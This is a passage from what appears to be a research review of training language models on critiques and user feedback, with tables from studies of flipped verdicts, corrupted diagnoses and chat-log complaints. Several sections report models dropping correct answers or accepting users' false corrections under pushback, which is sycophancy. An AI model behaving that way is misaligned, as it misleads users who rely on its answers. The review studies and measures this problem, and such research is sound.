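| Critique in the training prompt | MATH-500 | AMC23 | AIME24 |
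|---|---|---|---|
| Original critique | 55.5 | 31.7 | 12.2 |
| Generic sentence | 54.0 | 26.7 | 7.8 |
| Critique of another problem | 53.3 | 18.3 | 6.7 |
| No training | 50.6 | 22.5 | 3.3 |

Specific, relevant critiques gave the best results on all three benchmarks. On GSM8K, an easier set of school maths problems, the three versions scored almost the same.

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues conclude that irrelevant critiques mislead training, because training on them gave lower scores than training on the generic sentence. The evidence comes mostly from AMC23, where the gap is 8.4 points. AMC23 appears to have 40 problems, because the paper's single-run scores move in steps of 2.5 points, so the gap is between three and four problems. On AIME24, which has 30 problems, the gap is one problem in one of the three runs. On MATH-500, the gap of 0.7 points is also close to the variation between runs.

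It would be a little surprising for irrelevant critiques to do real harm here. The refined answer never depended on them, so the student could have learned to ignore them and work from the question, as it must in the test. One pass over 10,000 examples may have been too little training for it to learn this.

The experiment also doesn't test whether a false critique would lead the teacher to write a false refined answer, which is the most obvious way a bad critique could do damage. All three versions used the same refined answers, which the teacher had written with the original critiques in view. In normal use, the teacher reads the critique before it writes the refined answer, so an error in the critique could end up in the training target. The refined answer can follow the critique closely. In one of the paper's examples, the critique of a chemistry answer redoes the entire calculation,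 and the refined answer repeats its figures.

The paper also includes a test of what it calls critique correctness, which varied how often the student's first answer was right. Five models trained on 25,000 examples each, with a different share of right first answers in each set. The average score was 38.6 when every first answer was right, 39.9 when half were and 36.8 when none were. The paper takes this as a sign that a mixture teaches the model to judge whether a critique is valid. But the experiment did not make the critiques less accurate. An accurate critic would have praised the right answers and corrected the wrong ones in all five sets.

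The mixture also changed how informative the critiques were. A model judge rated 93.7% of critiques of wrong answers as both informative and specific, compared with 70.8% of critiques of right answers. So the set with only wrong answers had the highest share of informative, specific critiques but the worst result. It contained no examples in which the right response to a critique was to keep the answer, which may matter for developers who train only on complaints.

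Wang, Yue and Chen's critique fine-tuning trains the model to write the critique, so the model learns to imitate any mistakes in it. In CGD, such mistakes matter only if they affect the refined answer.

Results with different teachers fit this distinction. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with CGD, and it averaged 50.4 with critiques and refined answers from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 49.0 with those from S1.1-32B, a weaker open model. Critique fine-tuning dropped more, from 48.9 with GPT-4o's critiques to a reported average of 46.9 with S1.1-32B's. The five scores the paper lists for that second version average 42.2, which would make the drop larger. But Wang, Yue and Chen had released the GPT-4o version, so its training may have differed in other ways.

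Training a model to write critiques can make it worse at following instructions, even when the critiques are accurate. Llama-3.1-8B's score on an instruction-following test fell from 76.9 to 55.6 after critique fine-tuning on GPT-4o's critiques, but only to 76.1 after CGD. In two of the paper's examples, the model trained on critiques ended an ordinary answer with "Conclusion: right", as a critique would end.

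### Wrong answers and wrong reasoning as training targets

When a false comment produces a false refinement, the model trains on a bad answer. Two studies have trained models on such deliberately wrong material, though not on comments.

In *Disentangling Self-Distillation*, Zuin, Huet and colleagues (2026) used reference solutions that consistently contradicted what the models had learned before. The answer to one arithmetic problem was 4, but the reference solution gave 3 because it treated all the numbers as base nine, which the prompt didn't mention. In another task, the reference solutions rotated the compass by 90 degrees, so that "down" meant "left". As with comments in SDPO, the teacher saw the reference solution but the student didn't.

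The models could learn these rules, but they learned considerably more when the teacher wrote the training text while seeing the reference solution than when the student wrote it and the teacher only scored it. This choice made much less difference on ordinary tasks. Fine-tuning directly on the reference solutions taught most tasks best, but it damaged the models' general abilities more than most self-distillation settings did at the same level of learning.

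This suggests that SDPO may be slower to learn a consistent falsehood than methods that train on rewritten answers, such as ILF. SDPO only rescores what the model has already written, and a model that counts in base ten rarely writes a base-nine solution for the teacher to reward. For the same reason, SDPO would also be slower to learn from true feedback that contradicts the model's habits.

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, corrupted the reasoning and then checked whether reinforcement learning could repair the damage. They first examined wrong solutions from a one-billion-parameter model and found six common types of error, such as a slip in arithmetic, an invented number or a forgotten step. A program then inserted these errors into correct solutions to GSM8K problems and carried the consequences through the rest of each solution.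 For example, one correct solution calculates 12 × 3/2 = 18 students, but the corrupted version multiplies by 2 instead of dividing and gets 72.

The researchers varied the type of error, its position and the share of corrupted traces, from 10% to 100%. They corrupted the reasoning, the final answer or both. This made 361 training sets, including one uncorrupted set for comparison. They fine-tuned the model on each set and then trained it further with GRPO on the original problems. The table shows the share of test problems that the model solved in at least one of two attempts.

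| Fine-tuning data | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Correct traces | 43.61% | 60.71% |
| Corrupted traces only (average) | 13.80% | about 60% |
| No fine-tuning | – | 35.00% |

GRPO repaired nearly all of the damage. After fine-tuning on the worst corrupted set, the model could solve almost no problems. After GRPO, the lowest score from any corrupted set was only 1.83 points below that of the model that had started from correct traces. A model's score after fine-tuning barely predicted its score after GRPO.

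Before the repair, traces with correct reasoning and a wrong final answer did the most damage, and those with wrong reasoning and a right final answer did the least. This is fairly good news for methods that filter refinements with an answer checker, since the only corrupted traces that can pass are those with a right final answer. However, the test, like the checker, looked only at final answers, so it could have missed flawed reasoning learned from the traces.

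Misra and colleagues argue that fine-tuning mainly taught the model how to lay out a solution, and that GRPO then taught it to reason. They tried fine-tuning on eight three-line examples with nonsense sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26. After GRPO, this model solved 69.30% of the problems, compared with about 60% after fine-tuning on thousands of correct solutions or on corrupted ones. Extensive fine-tuning on either kind may have limited what the model tried during GRPO.

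The conditions for repair were close to ideal. GRPO used the same kind of problems as the corrupted traces, with a correct final answer for each, and they were easy enough for a small model to solve some by chance. A developer who trains on false comments about summaries or emails has no such answer key. Even if there were one, GRPO would not correct an error the model had learned from false comments if the answer check didn't detect it, like the call to `set()` when no test contains a repeated number.

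## Experiments that give a trained model misleading feedback

Several groups have shown trained models false comments on their answers and let them try again. The weights stay fixed in these tests, so they measure whether a model follows a bad comment, not what it retains. But unlike the training experiments, these tests include comments that researchers made false on purpose.

### Flipped verdicts and corrupted diagnoses

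Li and colleagues ran the most detailed of these tests on models they had trained with GRPO, Critique-GRPO and MulFeRL, which brings in comments only when every attempt at a problem has failed. Each model answered the questions in eight benchmarks, received one comment and answered again. The comments came in four variants:

- **Verdict only:** the comment gives a right-or-wrong verdict and nothing else.
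- **Flipped verdict:** the comment is a written critique based on the opposite of the true verdict. A right answer presumably gets an invented fault, and a wrong one gets approval.
- **Corrupted diagnosis:** the comment is a written critique with a false account of what went wrong.
- **Full critique:** the comment names the mistake and lists steps to fix it.

The table gives average scores over five runs for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The paper reports the corrupted diagnosis only for MulFeRL.

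| Comment before the retry | GRPO | Critique-GRPO | MulFeRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first answer) | 61.24 | 63.65 | 68.36 |
| Verdict only | 62.68 | 63.92 | 69.09 |
| Flipped verdict | 58.70 | 60.88 | 66.19 |
| Corrupted diagnosis | – | – | 67.04 |
| Full critique | 64.76 | 67.05 | 72.05 |

Flipping the verdict in the feedback lowered the scores of all three models by two to three points. The score fell by 2.54 points for the GRPO model, which was trained without comments, and by 2.17 for the MulFeRL model and 2.77 for the Critique-GRPO model, which were trained with them. The differences between these drops are small compared with the variation between runs. Training on feedback therefore did not by itself make a model immune to false feedback, but it didn't clearly make the model easier to mislead either.

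The ranking also depends on one benchmark, TheoremQA, where the flipped verdict lowered the GRPO model's score by 10 points and the MulFeRL model's by about 3. On the other seven benchmarks, the average drop was 1.5 points for GRPO, 2.0 for MulFeRL and 2.3 for Critique-GRPO.

False approval of a wrong answer can't lower the score, so the models must have replaced some right answers with wrong ones. Still, a true critique helped more than a flipped verdict hurt. If the MulFeRL model got flipped verdicts on a random share w of its answers and full critiques on the rest, its expected score would be 72.05 − 5.86w, which is higher than its first-answer score when w is below 63%. However, GPT-4o wrote the full critiques, and most users would write less helpful ones.

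The results were similar for the second model, Qwen2.5-7B-Base. A flipped verdict lowered the score by 1.85 points after GRPO, 2.51 after Critique-GRPO and 2.48 after MulFeRL, and a full critique raised it by 3.86 to 5.46 points.

MulFeRL's retry prompt probably made the test easier. Its instructions are to solve the problem again from scratch and use the feedback only as hints, and it omits the earlier solution. A model is under more pressure to follow the feedback when a user says "fix this line".

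MulFeRL normally inserts the comment in a marked slot at the start of the model's reasoning. For comparison, Li and colleagues also trained a version that received the same comments as ordinary prompt text. The table shows how much each comment changed the score relative to the same model's first answers.

| Comment | Qwen3-4B, slot | Qwen3-4B, no slot | Qwen2.5-7B, slot | Qwen2.5-7B, no slot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
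| Verdict only | +0.73 | +0.44 | +1.04 | +0.67 |
| Flipped verdict | −2.17 | −2.89 | −2.48 | −3.33 |
| Corrupted diagnosis | −1.32 | −2.04 | −1.46 | −2.41 |
| Full critique | +3.69 | +3.39 | +5.46 | +4.70 |

With the slot, both models lost less from false comments and gained more from true ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the slot makes a model less sensitive to misleading feedback. But for Qwen3-4B, nearly all the protection against flipped verdicts comes from one benchmark, TheoremQA. On the other seven, the flipped verdict lowered its score by 2.0 points with the slot and 2.2 without it.

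### A nonsensical critique

Kapusuzoglu and colleagues ran a much smaller test on a model trained with CGD, their method of training a student model to write refined answers from a prompt that includes a critique. They gave this model and the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the same problem twice, once with its real critique and once with a nonsensical one.

The problem in the paper's appendix is to find the smallest positive integer divisible by five distinct primes, which is 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2310. Both models got it right with the real critique. When given a nonsensical critique about unrelated matters, such as the quadratic formula, the CGD model still answered 2310. The original model began listing multiples of each prime, looking for a common one, and got the answer wrong.

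Kapusuzoglu and colleagues infer that CGD teaches a model to judge whether a critique is valid and to ignore it if it isn't. They mention similar cases in algebra and geometry. They consider this consistent with their finding that irrelevant critiques during training lowered scores, because they think a model has to train on good critiques before it can discard bad ones.

A few case studies are weak evidence for this. The CGD model had trained on 100,000 prompts that contained critiques, so it may just have been more used to the format. A remark about the quadratic formula is also closer to irrelevant feedback than to wrong feedback, and a model can ignore it without checking any claim. Advice to call `set()` on a list would be a harder test, because it is about the task and sounds reasonable. Kapusuzoglu and colleagues leave a systematic study of adversarial critiques to future work.

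### Giving up right answers

A model that ignored every comment would be safe from false corrections but couldn't benefit from true ones. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) therefore used the same challenge to measure both errors, abandoning a right answer and keeping a wrong one. Four small models answered multiple-choice questions, and the user always replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" This reply is wrong when the model's answer is right, and uninformative when the answer is wrong.

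Let a be the share of first answers that are right, k the share of right answers that the model gives up, and c the share of wrong answers that it corrects. The challenge then changes accuracy by

(1 − a)c − ak

so it helps only if a is below c / (c + k). The better a model already is at a task, the more right answers it can lose.

The outcome depended heavily on how much the model could write before its final answer. The table shows some results on two sets of exam questions, MMLU and ARC-Challenge.

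| Model and questions | Reply limit in tokens | Right answers given up | Wrong answers corrected | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |
| OLMo-2 7B, ARC-Challenge | 1,024 | 12.8% | 36.8% | −1.2 |

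With more room, the Qwen models corrected far more of their wrong answers, but they gave up right answers at least about as often as before. Replacing every wrong answer with one of the other three options at random would correct only a third of them, so random switching can't explain a correction rate of 43%. OLMo-2's estimated loss fits the formula, since its first answers were right 76.6% of the time, above its break-even point of 74.2%.

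Lee also tried to make Qwen3-4B stick to its answers more firmly by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations when it had to answer without reasoning. The strongest useful setting cut the share of right answers the model gave up from 6.1% to zero, but it also cut the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Instructing the model not to change an answer without a reason had no measurable effect.

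*Not One Belief* (2026) reports a less favourable result for conversational question answering. Empty challenges made models give up correct answers, but neither challenges nor repeated questions corrected wrong ones. The type of question may explain the difference. A model can work through a multiple-choice problem again and find its mistake, but thinking longer doesn't help much if it never learned the fact it needs.

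### When models accept a false correction

Users often propose a specific wrong answer rather than just express doubt. Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* with eight recent models, including Claude-Sonnet-5 and GPT-5.6-Luna, with reasoning turned off. In each conversation, the user asked a question and then pushed the same wrong answer or opinion three times. The models accepted false answers to simple factual questions in 1.3% of conversations.

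Logic puzzles gave a more precise measure of how hard a claim is to check. A program calculated the smallest number of clues that together rule out the wrong answer. When one clue was enough, the models accepted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time. When ruling it out took 12 or 16 clues, they accepted it 48.0% of the time.

Yang and colleagues then used a model's first answers to the same puzzle in other conversations to judge whether it could solve that puzzle. On the harder puzzles, models gave in 3.5% of the time when they could usually solve the puzzle and 35.5% of the time when they almost never could. So in most cases where a model gave in, it had no correct answer to abandon.

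This pattern is a problem for training methods that use critiques only on problems where every attempt has failed. A model probably can't judge critiques well on those problems, so it is more likely to follow a false one. Checking the answer it gives on the retry limits the damage.

At maximum reasoning effort, the rate at which Claude-Sonnet-5 accepted wrong answers to the harder puzzles fell from 19.2% to zero, and GPT-5.6-Luna's rate fell from 12.5% to zero. But Claude-Sonnet-5 ran out of tokens on some of the largest problems, so its two rates don't cover the same conversations. In the conversations where it gave an answer at both settings, its rate fell by 7.8 points.

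Emotional appeals and logical fallacies were no more persuasive than plain repetition. Across all the questions, including matters of opinion, models adopted the user's position 15.0% of the time after plain repetition, 12.9% after fallacies and 13.2% after emotional appeals. In 84% of the cases where the model ended up agreeing, it did so after the user's first attempt to persuade it.

A wrong suggestion seems to be more persuasive when it comes with a detailed argument. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) compares three ways of presenting an incorrect suggestion. The most disruptive by far included a mistaken solution that one of the tested models had written for the same exercise. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models without suggestions but were highly vulnerable to these solutions. Step-by-step reasoning gave no clear protection.

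A mistaken solution from a capable model resembles a critique much more than an emotional appeal does, so this result is probably a better guide to the false comments that an automatic critic would write. It also fits the earlier finding that critiques with reasons shift a teacher's probabilities more than critiques without them.

### Failing to apply true corrections

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied the opposite error under nearly ideal conditions. A model attempted a problem, and GPT-4.1 mini, which had the right answer and often a full solution, explained what was wrong. A program masked the final answer if it appeared in the comment. The model then tried again, up to ten times in all, with its earlier attempts and the comments on them in view.

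The five models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three Llama models, improved quickly over the first few rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared their accuracy with that of an ideal model that applied all the good feedback. On the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, even the best models remained 15 to 25 points below the ideal. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points.

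Another model, o4-mini, classified the apparent cause of failure for each problem that Claude 3.7 never solved. The table gives the results for Claude 3.7 without extended thinking.

| Benchmark | Didn't apply good feedback | Feedback was poor | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| GPQA | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

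Jiang and colleagues call the first category "feedback resistance", but it can include models that accepted a comment but couldn't make the correction. Some of the failures on multiple-choice questions do look like resistance. A model that never repeated an answer would solve any four-option question by the fourth attempt, but the models often kept returning to one or two options after being told these were wrong.

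To prevent repeated answers, the researchers sampled 25 answers at each retry and discarded any that the model had already given. Accuracy rose but stayed below the target. They found no clear link between resistance to feedback and the model's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. The questions that models kept getting wrong also differed from model to model.

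More informative comments did help. Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the AIME problems with GPT-4.1 mini's comments, 26.7 percentage points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

A newer model had little trouble with simpler faults. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, researchers had Gemini 3 Flash write four versions of each of 500 good answers, each with a different kind of fault. In one example, a database command that should delete only inactive users deletes every user. Models then revised the faulty answers, with or without a true comment about the fault.

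| Model revising the answer | Faults fixed without a comment | Faults fixed with a comment |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% |

Qwen3-8B left more than a fifth of the faults unfixed even with the comment. Gemini 3 Flash was revising faults it had planted itself, which may have made them easier for it to find.

### Training models to use comments

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a model to apply comments better through conversations between a student and a teacher. The teacher can be the same model as the student, but it also sees the reference solution or the results of hidden tests. When the student gives a wrong answer, the teacher comments without revealing the right one, and the student tries again. The student earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the right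 answer before its turns run out, and 0 otherwise.

After training on maths, Gemini 2.5 Flash became better at using a teacher's comments in other subjects. Its average score on abstract puzzles, competitive programming and linguistics problems rose from 31.9 to 38.9, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers left it at 31.9. Most of the gain came from the linguistics problems, where the score rose from 42 to 56.

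In one conversation about a differential equation, the original model gave the same wrong answer after each of two specific corrections. The trained model worked through the teacher's hints and found the right answer on its third attempt.

Klissarov and colleagues did not test the trained models with false comments. They say the same training could encourage sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users even when the users are wrong, and leave the question to future work.

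The student may learn to give in to any criticism. The teacher comments only after a wrong answer, so a student that changed its answer after every criticism would lose no reward during training. To discourage this, a developer could include conversations in which the teacher criticises a right answer and the student earns the reward by keeping it.

MulFeRL also trains models only on criticism of wrong answers, since comments appear only after eight failures. Yet flipped verdicts hurt the MulFeRL models about as much as they hurt the GRPO models. So this kind of training may not do much to make a model accept false criticism, although those tests covered just two models and one retry prompt.

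### Weak critics for strong models

People will increasingly have to check work by models more capable than they are. In their 2025 workshop paper, *Generate-Feedback-Refine*, Pan, Phang and colleagues studied a version of this problem by having models of different strengths write programs, comment on them and revise them. They found that weaker models sometimes gave feedback as effectively as stronger ones. Feedback and revision improved results consistently on two of three programming benchmarks. On the third, MBPP, feedback mainly helped when a weaker model had written the program.

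The reviser's strength may explain part of this. Gemini 3 Flash could fix most planted faults without any comment, so a better critic could help it only a little. A strong reviser may also detect a weak critic's false claim and leave the code unchanged.

A weak critic that helps with a single revision may still be a poor choice for training, as Qwen3-1.7B was for most of the methods Li and colleagues compared.

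### Why fixed weights cannot show the effect of training

We can't predict how much damage training on a comment would do from how much the comment worsens a model's retry, because each training method uses comments differently. If a false comment leads a model to replace a right answer with a wrong one, imitation learning without tests would train the model on the wrong answer, while MulFeRL wouldn't have requested a comment because the first answer was right.

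Self-distillation can do harm even when the retry succeeds. Suppose a false comment lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.9 to 0.6. The model will still usually give the right answer on a retry, so the test shows only a modest loss. But SDPO would train the model towards that 0.6 probability even when users ask the question without making a comment.

The tests also give a model only a few comments on each answer before starting over. In training, the same false claim might appear thousands of times, and small effects could add up.

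Training could also make the model more or less likely to follow later comments, and a test with fixed weights measures only how the model responds before that training.

In one experiment, Li and colleagues also varied the comments during training. Qwen3-4B trained with MulFeRL on verdicts alone scored 64.38 after a retry with a verdict, while the model trained on full critiques scored 69.09 after the same kind of retry. Training on full critiques therefore added 4.71 points, while replacing the verdict with a full critique at the retry added only 2.96. On Qwen2.5-7B the two effects were about equal, at 4.25 and 4.42 points.

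The paper does not report training any models on flipped verdicts or corrupted diagnoses. An experiment that did so would need to test the trained models without comments to see what they had retained. It would then need to test them with both true and false comments to see whether training had changed which comments they follow.

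## What users' feedback in real conversations contains

In the experiments so far, someone usually knew which comments were true. But a developer who trains on chat logs gets comments that nobody has checked, mixed in with messages that aren't comments. Several groups have searched public logs for feedback and tried to work out how useful it is.

### Finding comments in chat logs

Most of this work uses two collections. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations from a site where people try out and compare models, so many of its messages are tests. WildChat comes from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in exchange for sharing their conversations, and its tasks are longer and closer to everyday use.

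In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024) adapted five categories of feedback from earlier research on dialogue. One of the three researchers read the first 300 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M with more than one user message. Removing offensive and non-English conversations left 223, of which 77 contained feedback, with 101 comments in total. The examples below are invented comments of each kind about the sorting function.

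| Category | Example | Comments found |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing the request | "I meant sort them by size." | 37 |
| Correction | "No, the largest should come first." | 18 |
| Complaint without correction | "That's wrong." | 13 |
| Request for clarification | "Are you sure it handles repeats?" | 24 |
| Praise | "Great, thanks!" | 9 |

These categories classify comments by form, regardless of whether they are true, so the bad advice to call `set()` counts as a correction, just as good advice would.

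Human annotators don't always agree on what counts as feedback. A second annotator's labels matched the first's with a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When both identified feedback, they chose the same category 79% of the time.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues searched the rest of the logs by giving the model Mixtral-8x7B a prompt that defined the categories and told it to copy out any feedback it found. On the hand-labelled conversations it returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, a precision of 43%. Its recall was 58%. Some of the errors are debatable. One user asked a model how it worked and then wrote, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for clarification, while the annotator had labelled it a new question. Including the categories in the prompt did help, because when the prompt asked only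 for signs of satisfaction, Mixtral returned 693 passages and none matched the human labels.

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations and wrote a new prompt, with worked examples, for detecting feedback. In full conversations, GPT-4o-mini found 36% of the feedback with the new prompt and 27% with the older one, but its precision fell from 76% to 61%. These figures are rough. The paper reports 42% accuracy for deciding whether a message is feedback, and 55% for the harder task of also separating praise from complaints. Merging two labels can't lower accuracy on the same messages, so the two accuracy figures must measure different things.

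Coding sessions seem somewhat easier to label. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents. Two people labelled pushback, meaning corrections, rejections and reports of failure, and agreed with a kappa of 0.83. The model that labelled the full dataset matched human labels 79% of the time on whether a message was pushback, and 67% of the time on the kind of pushback.

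Estimates of how often users give feedback vary. In *WildFeedback* (2024), GPT-4 found dissatisfaction in about 9% of 148,715 conversations and satisfaction in about 4%. Baumann and colleagues report pushback after about 46% of prompts to coding agents. Much of the gap probably comes from the setting, since developers work through many rounds on the same piece of code.

Users comment on only some of a model's mistakes. Potts and Sudhof (2026) analysed 100,000 WildChat conversations in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* and found that users gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of failures. A developer who treats silence as approval would therefore reinforce many bad answers.

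### Rewriting answers with users' complaints

Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on about 8,400 answers that users had praised. An annotator preferred the largest one's answers to those of the original model 77% of the time, but almost any chat data might have helped, because the original had never been trained as a chat assistant. When the team trained on randomly chosen answers from the same logs, GPT-4 preferred the result to the original 75% of the time, compared with 78% for the praised answers. Adding complaints as negative examples raised the latter figure to 79%.

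Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of a complaint helps a model write a better answer. They took 1,000 exchanges with complaints from each of the two collections and had GPT-4o-mini write two new answers to each original request. It wrote a fresh answer from the request alone, and a revision from the request, the original answer and the complaint. A reward model then compared the two, given either the request alone or the request and the complaint.

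| What the reward model saw | Revision beat fresh answer, LMSYS | Revision beat fresh answer, WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Request and complaint | 48% | 44% |
| Request only | 19% | 9% |

Even with the complaint in view, the revisions won slightly less than half the time. The second row matters more for training, because later users will make the request without the complaint. If a user asks for a plot and later asks for a label on the y-axis, the revision includes a label that the original request didn't mention.

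One weakness of the comparison is that the revision drew on both the old answer and the complaint, while the fresh answer drew on neither. GPT-4o-mini was generally stronger than the models in the logs, and it may have kept some of their mistakes when it revised their answers. The low win rates could come from the old answer as much as from the complaint.

Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on sets of 20,000 conversations, training them to produce either fresh answers or revisions. They tested the models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short two-part questions, and on 500 questions from WildBench, whose tasks are longer and more complex. GPT-4 graded both. The scores below are averages over five training runs, all on requests that had drawn complaints.

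| Model and conversations | MT-Bench, fresh answers | MT-Bench, revisions | WildBench, fresh answers | WildBench, revisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.65 | 24.47 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 48.97 | 41.47 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 27.97 | 23.38 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.66 | 31.80 |

The revisions helped in three of the four comparisons on MT-Bench and made no difference in the other, but they hurt in every comparison on WildBench. Vicuna scored 26.0 on WildBench before any training and lower after learning from the revisions, even though a stronger model had written them.

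Users' complaints weren't a good guide to which requests to use for further training. Models trained on new answers to randomly chosen requests did at least as well on WildBench as models trained on new answers to requests that had drawn complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks differ in how fully they specify a task. Training on revisions teaches a model to guess what a user left unsaid. That may help with a short question, but WildBench's prompts tend to give clear, detailed instructions, and a model follows them less closely when it adds things the user didn't request.

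### Whether model judges overlook corrections

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, a 2026 reply from Don-Yehiya's team, argues that the comments are useful but the evaluation hides this. It compares two revisions of the same faulty answer, only one of which is written with access to the comment. This avoids the weakness in the earlier design.

Besides the planted faults, the team tested 1,000 real comments from chat logs. Gemini 3.1 Pro checked whether each revision had dealt with the problem. It also compared the two revisions without seeing the comment. The last column covers only cases where the revision made with the comment had fixed the problem and the other had not, so a reliable judge should have preferred the revision that fixed it every time.

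| Faults and revising model | Fixed without comment | Fixed with comment | Judge preferred the only fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.8% |
| Real comments, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34.0% |
| Real comments, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54.0% |

(For planted faults and Qwen3-8B, the paper's tables give 49.2% and 80.8% as the rates of fixing, instead of the 42.7% and 77.9% in its text. The comment helps by a similar amount in both versions.)

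The judge could detect the planted faults in a simpler comparison. When it compared an original answer with the same answer with a fault added, it chose the original at least 96.6% of the time. Two separate revisions differ in many other ways, and those written without a comment changed the style more. The judge seems to have favoured these style changes and missed the remaining error.

A model judge was worse at spotting faults that a similar model couldn't fix. In one test, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions by Qwen3-8B, one written with a comment and one without, where only the first was correct. Gemini chose correctly 87.7% of the time when it had been able to fix the same fault unaided, and 72.2% when it had needed the comment. User comments are most valuable for faults a model can't find alone, so a developer who uses a model judge to select training answers may discard the most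 useful corrections.

The team tried to get both benefits with Gemini 3 Flash by polishing an answer first and then applying the comment. The judge still preferred an answer polished twice without the comment, by 57.3% to 28.9%. In 123 cases, only the answer with the comment had fixed the fault, and the judge preferred it in just 34.2% of them.

This bias may explain part of what Liu and colleagues found, since they relied on a reward model and on GPT-4 as the grader. It can't easily explain all of it, because GPT-4 gave higher scores to the models trained on revisions in most of the MT-Bench comparisons. Don-Yehiya's team expects its findings to carry over to training, but trained no models to test this.

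The team also tested vaguer comments, using 100 questions for each type of planted fault. The table shows how often each model fixed the fault.

| Comment | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Says only that the answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Says what the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Says how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

So an uninformative comment can still help, probably because it prompts the model to look for a mistake. The one exception was when the planted fault reversed a cause and its effect. Gemini fixed 84.8% of those answers without a comment and only 79.6% when told that the answer was wrong, but a difference of about five percentage points may be chance. The experiment didn't include false complaints about good answers.

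### When following the comment isn't an improvement

People checked the judge's verdicts on whether a revision had fixed the fault. For planted faults, where the researchers knew what was wrong, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of 0.81. For real comments the kappa was only 0.24, based on 63 cases. Kappa can be low even when two sets of labels mostly match, if nearly all the labels are the same, but 0.24 is still weak support for the figures of 89% and 53%.

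For real comments, the judge checked whether a revision did what the user asked. If the user advised calling `set()`, a revision that does so counts as fixed, while one that keeps the correct `sorted(xs)` counts as a failure. If the second judge then prefers `sorted(xs)`, the study counts that as a mistake. Some of that judge's rejections of "fixed" answers may therefore have been good decisions. The paper acknowledges that addressing a real comment doesn't guarantee that the problem is solved, and calls this measure an approximation.

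Label errors also matter more in the last column of the table than in the others, because it covers only cases where the two labels differ. Suppose the comment makes a real difference in 10% of cases, and in the rest both revisions succeed or both fail. Suppose also that each label is wrong 20% of the time, independently. Then 6.4% of all cases (0.8 × 0.8 × 10%) would be selected correctly and 14.4% (0.2 × 0.8 × 90%) by mistake. The judge should have preferred the revision with the comment in fewer than a third of the selected cases. The true error rate is unknown, and errors on two revisions of the same answer are probably related, which would reduce the effect. Still, the figures of 34% and 54% are much less certain than those for planted faults.

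The team also used Gemini 3 Flash to classify whether each real comment should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and kept the 47.9% that passed. For example, a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has given useful feedback, but the next person who asks for pasta may want cheese. A human annotator checked 165 of the model's decisions and agreed with 86.1% of them.

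The filter's prompt distinguishes general comments from personal ones. A comment passes if it identifies a problem such as a factual error or missing information, and the prompt has no separate label for comments that allege an error where none exists. Gemini may have rejected some of those comments anyway, but the human check wasn't designed to measure whether it did.

This filter may explain some of the disagreement between the two groups. Liu and colleagues used complaints of every kind, so many of their revisions would have met requirements missing from the original request, such as a vegan recipe for someone who had asked only for pasta. The reply shows that true comments can identify faults a model wouldn't find by itself and that model judges often undervalue the corrections, but not that training on unsorted complaints would improve answers for everyone.

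### Counting irrelevant, personal and false comments

Two figures from *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) suggest that about 70% of the messages users send after an answer are irrelevant as feedback. The researchers had a model classify 10,000 such messages from WildChat. About 82% expressed neither praise nor complaint, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. The researchers then read a sample of 200 and found that about 86% of the neutral messages were new requests unrelated to the previous answer. A method that trains on every next message, as SDPO can, also trains on the irrelevant ones.

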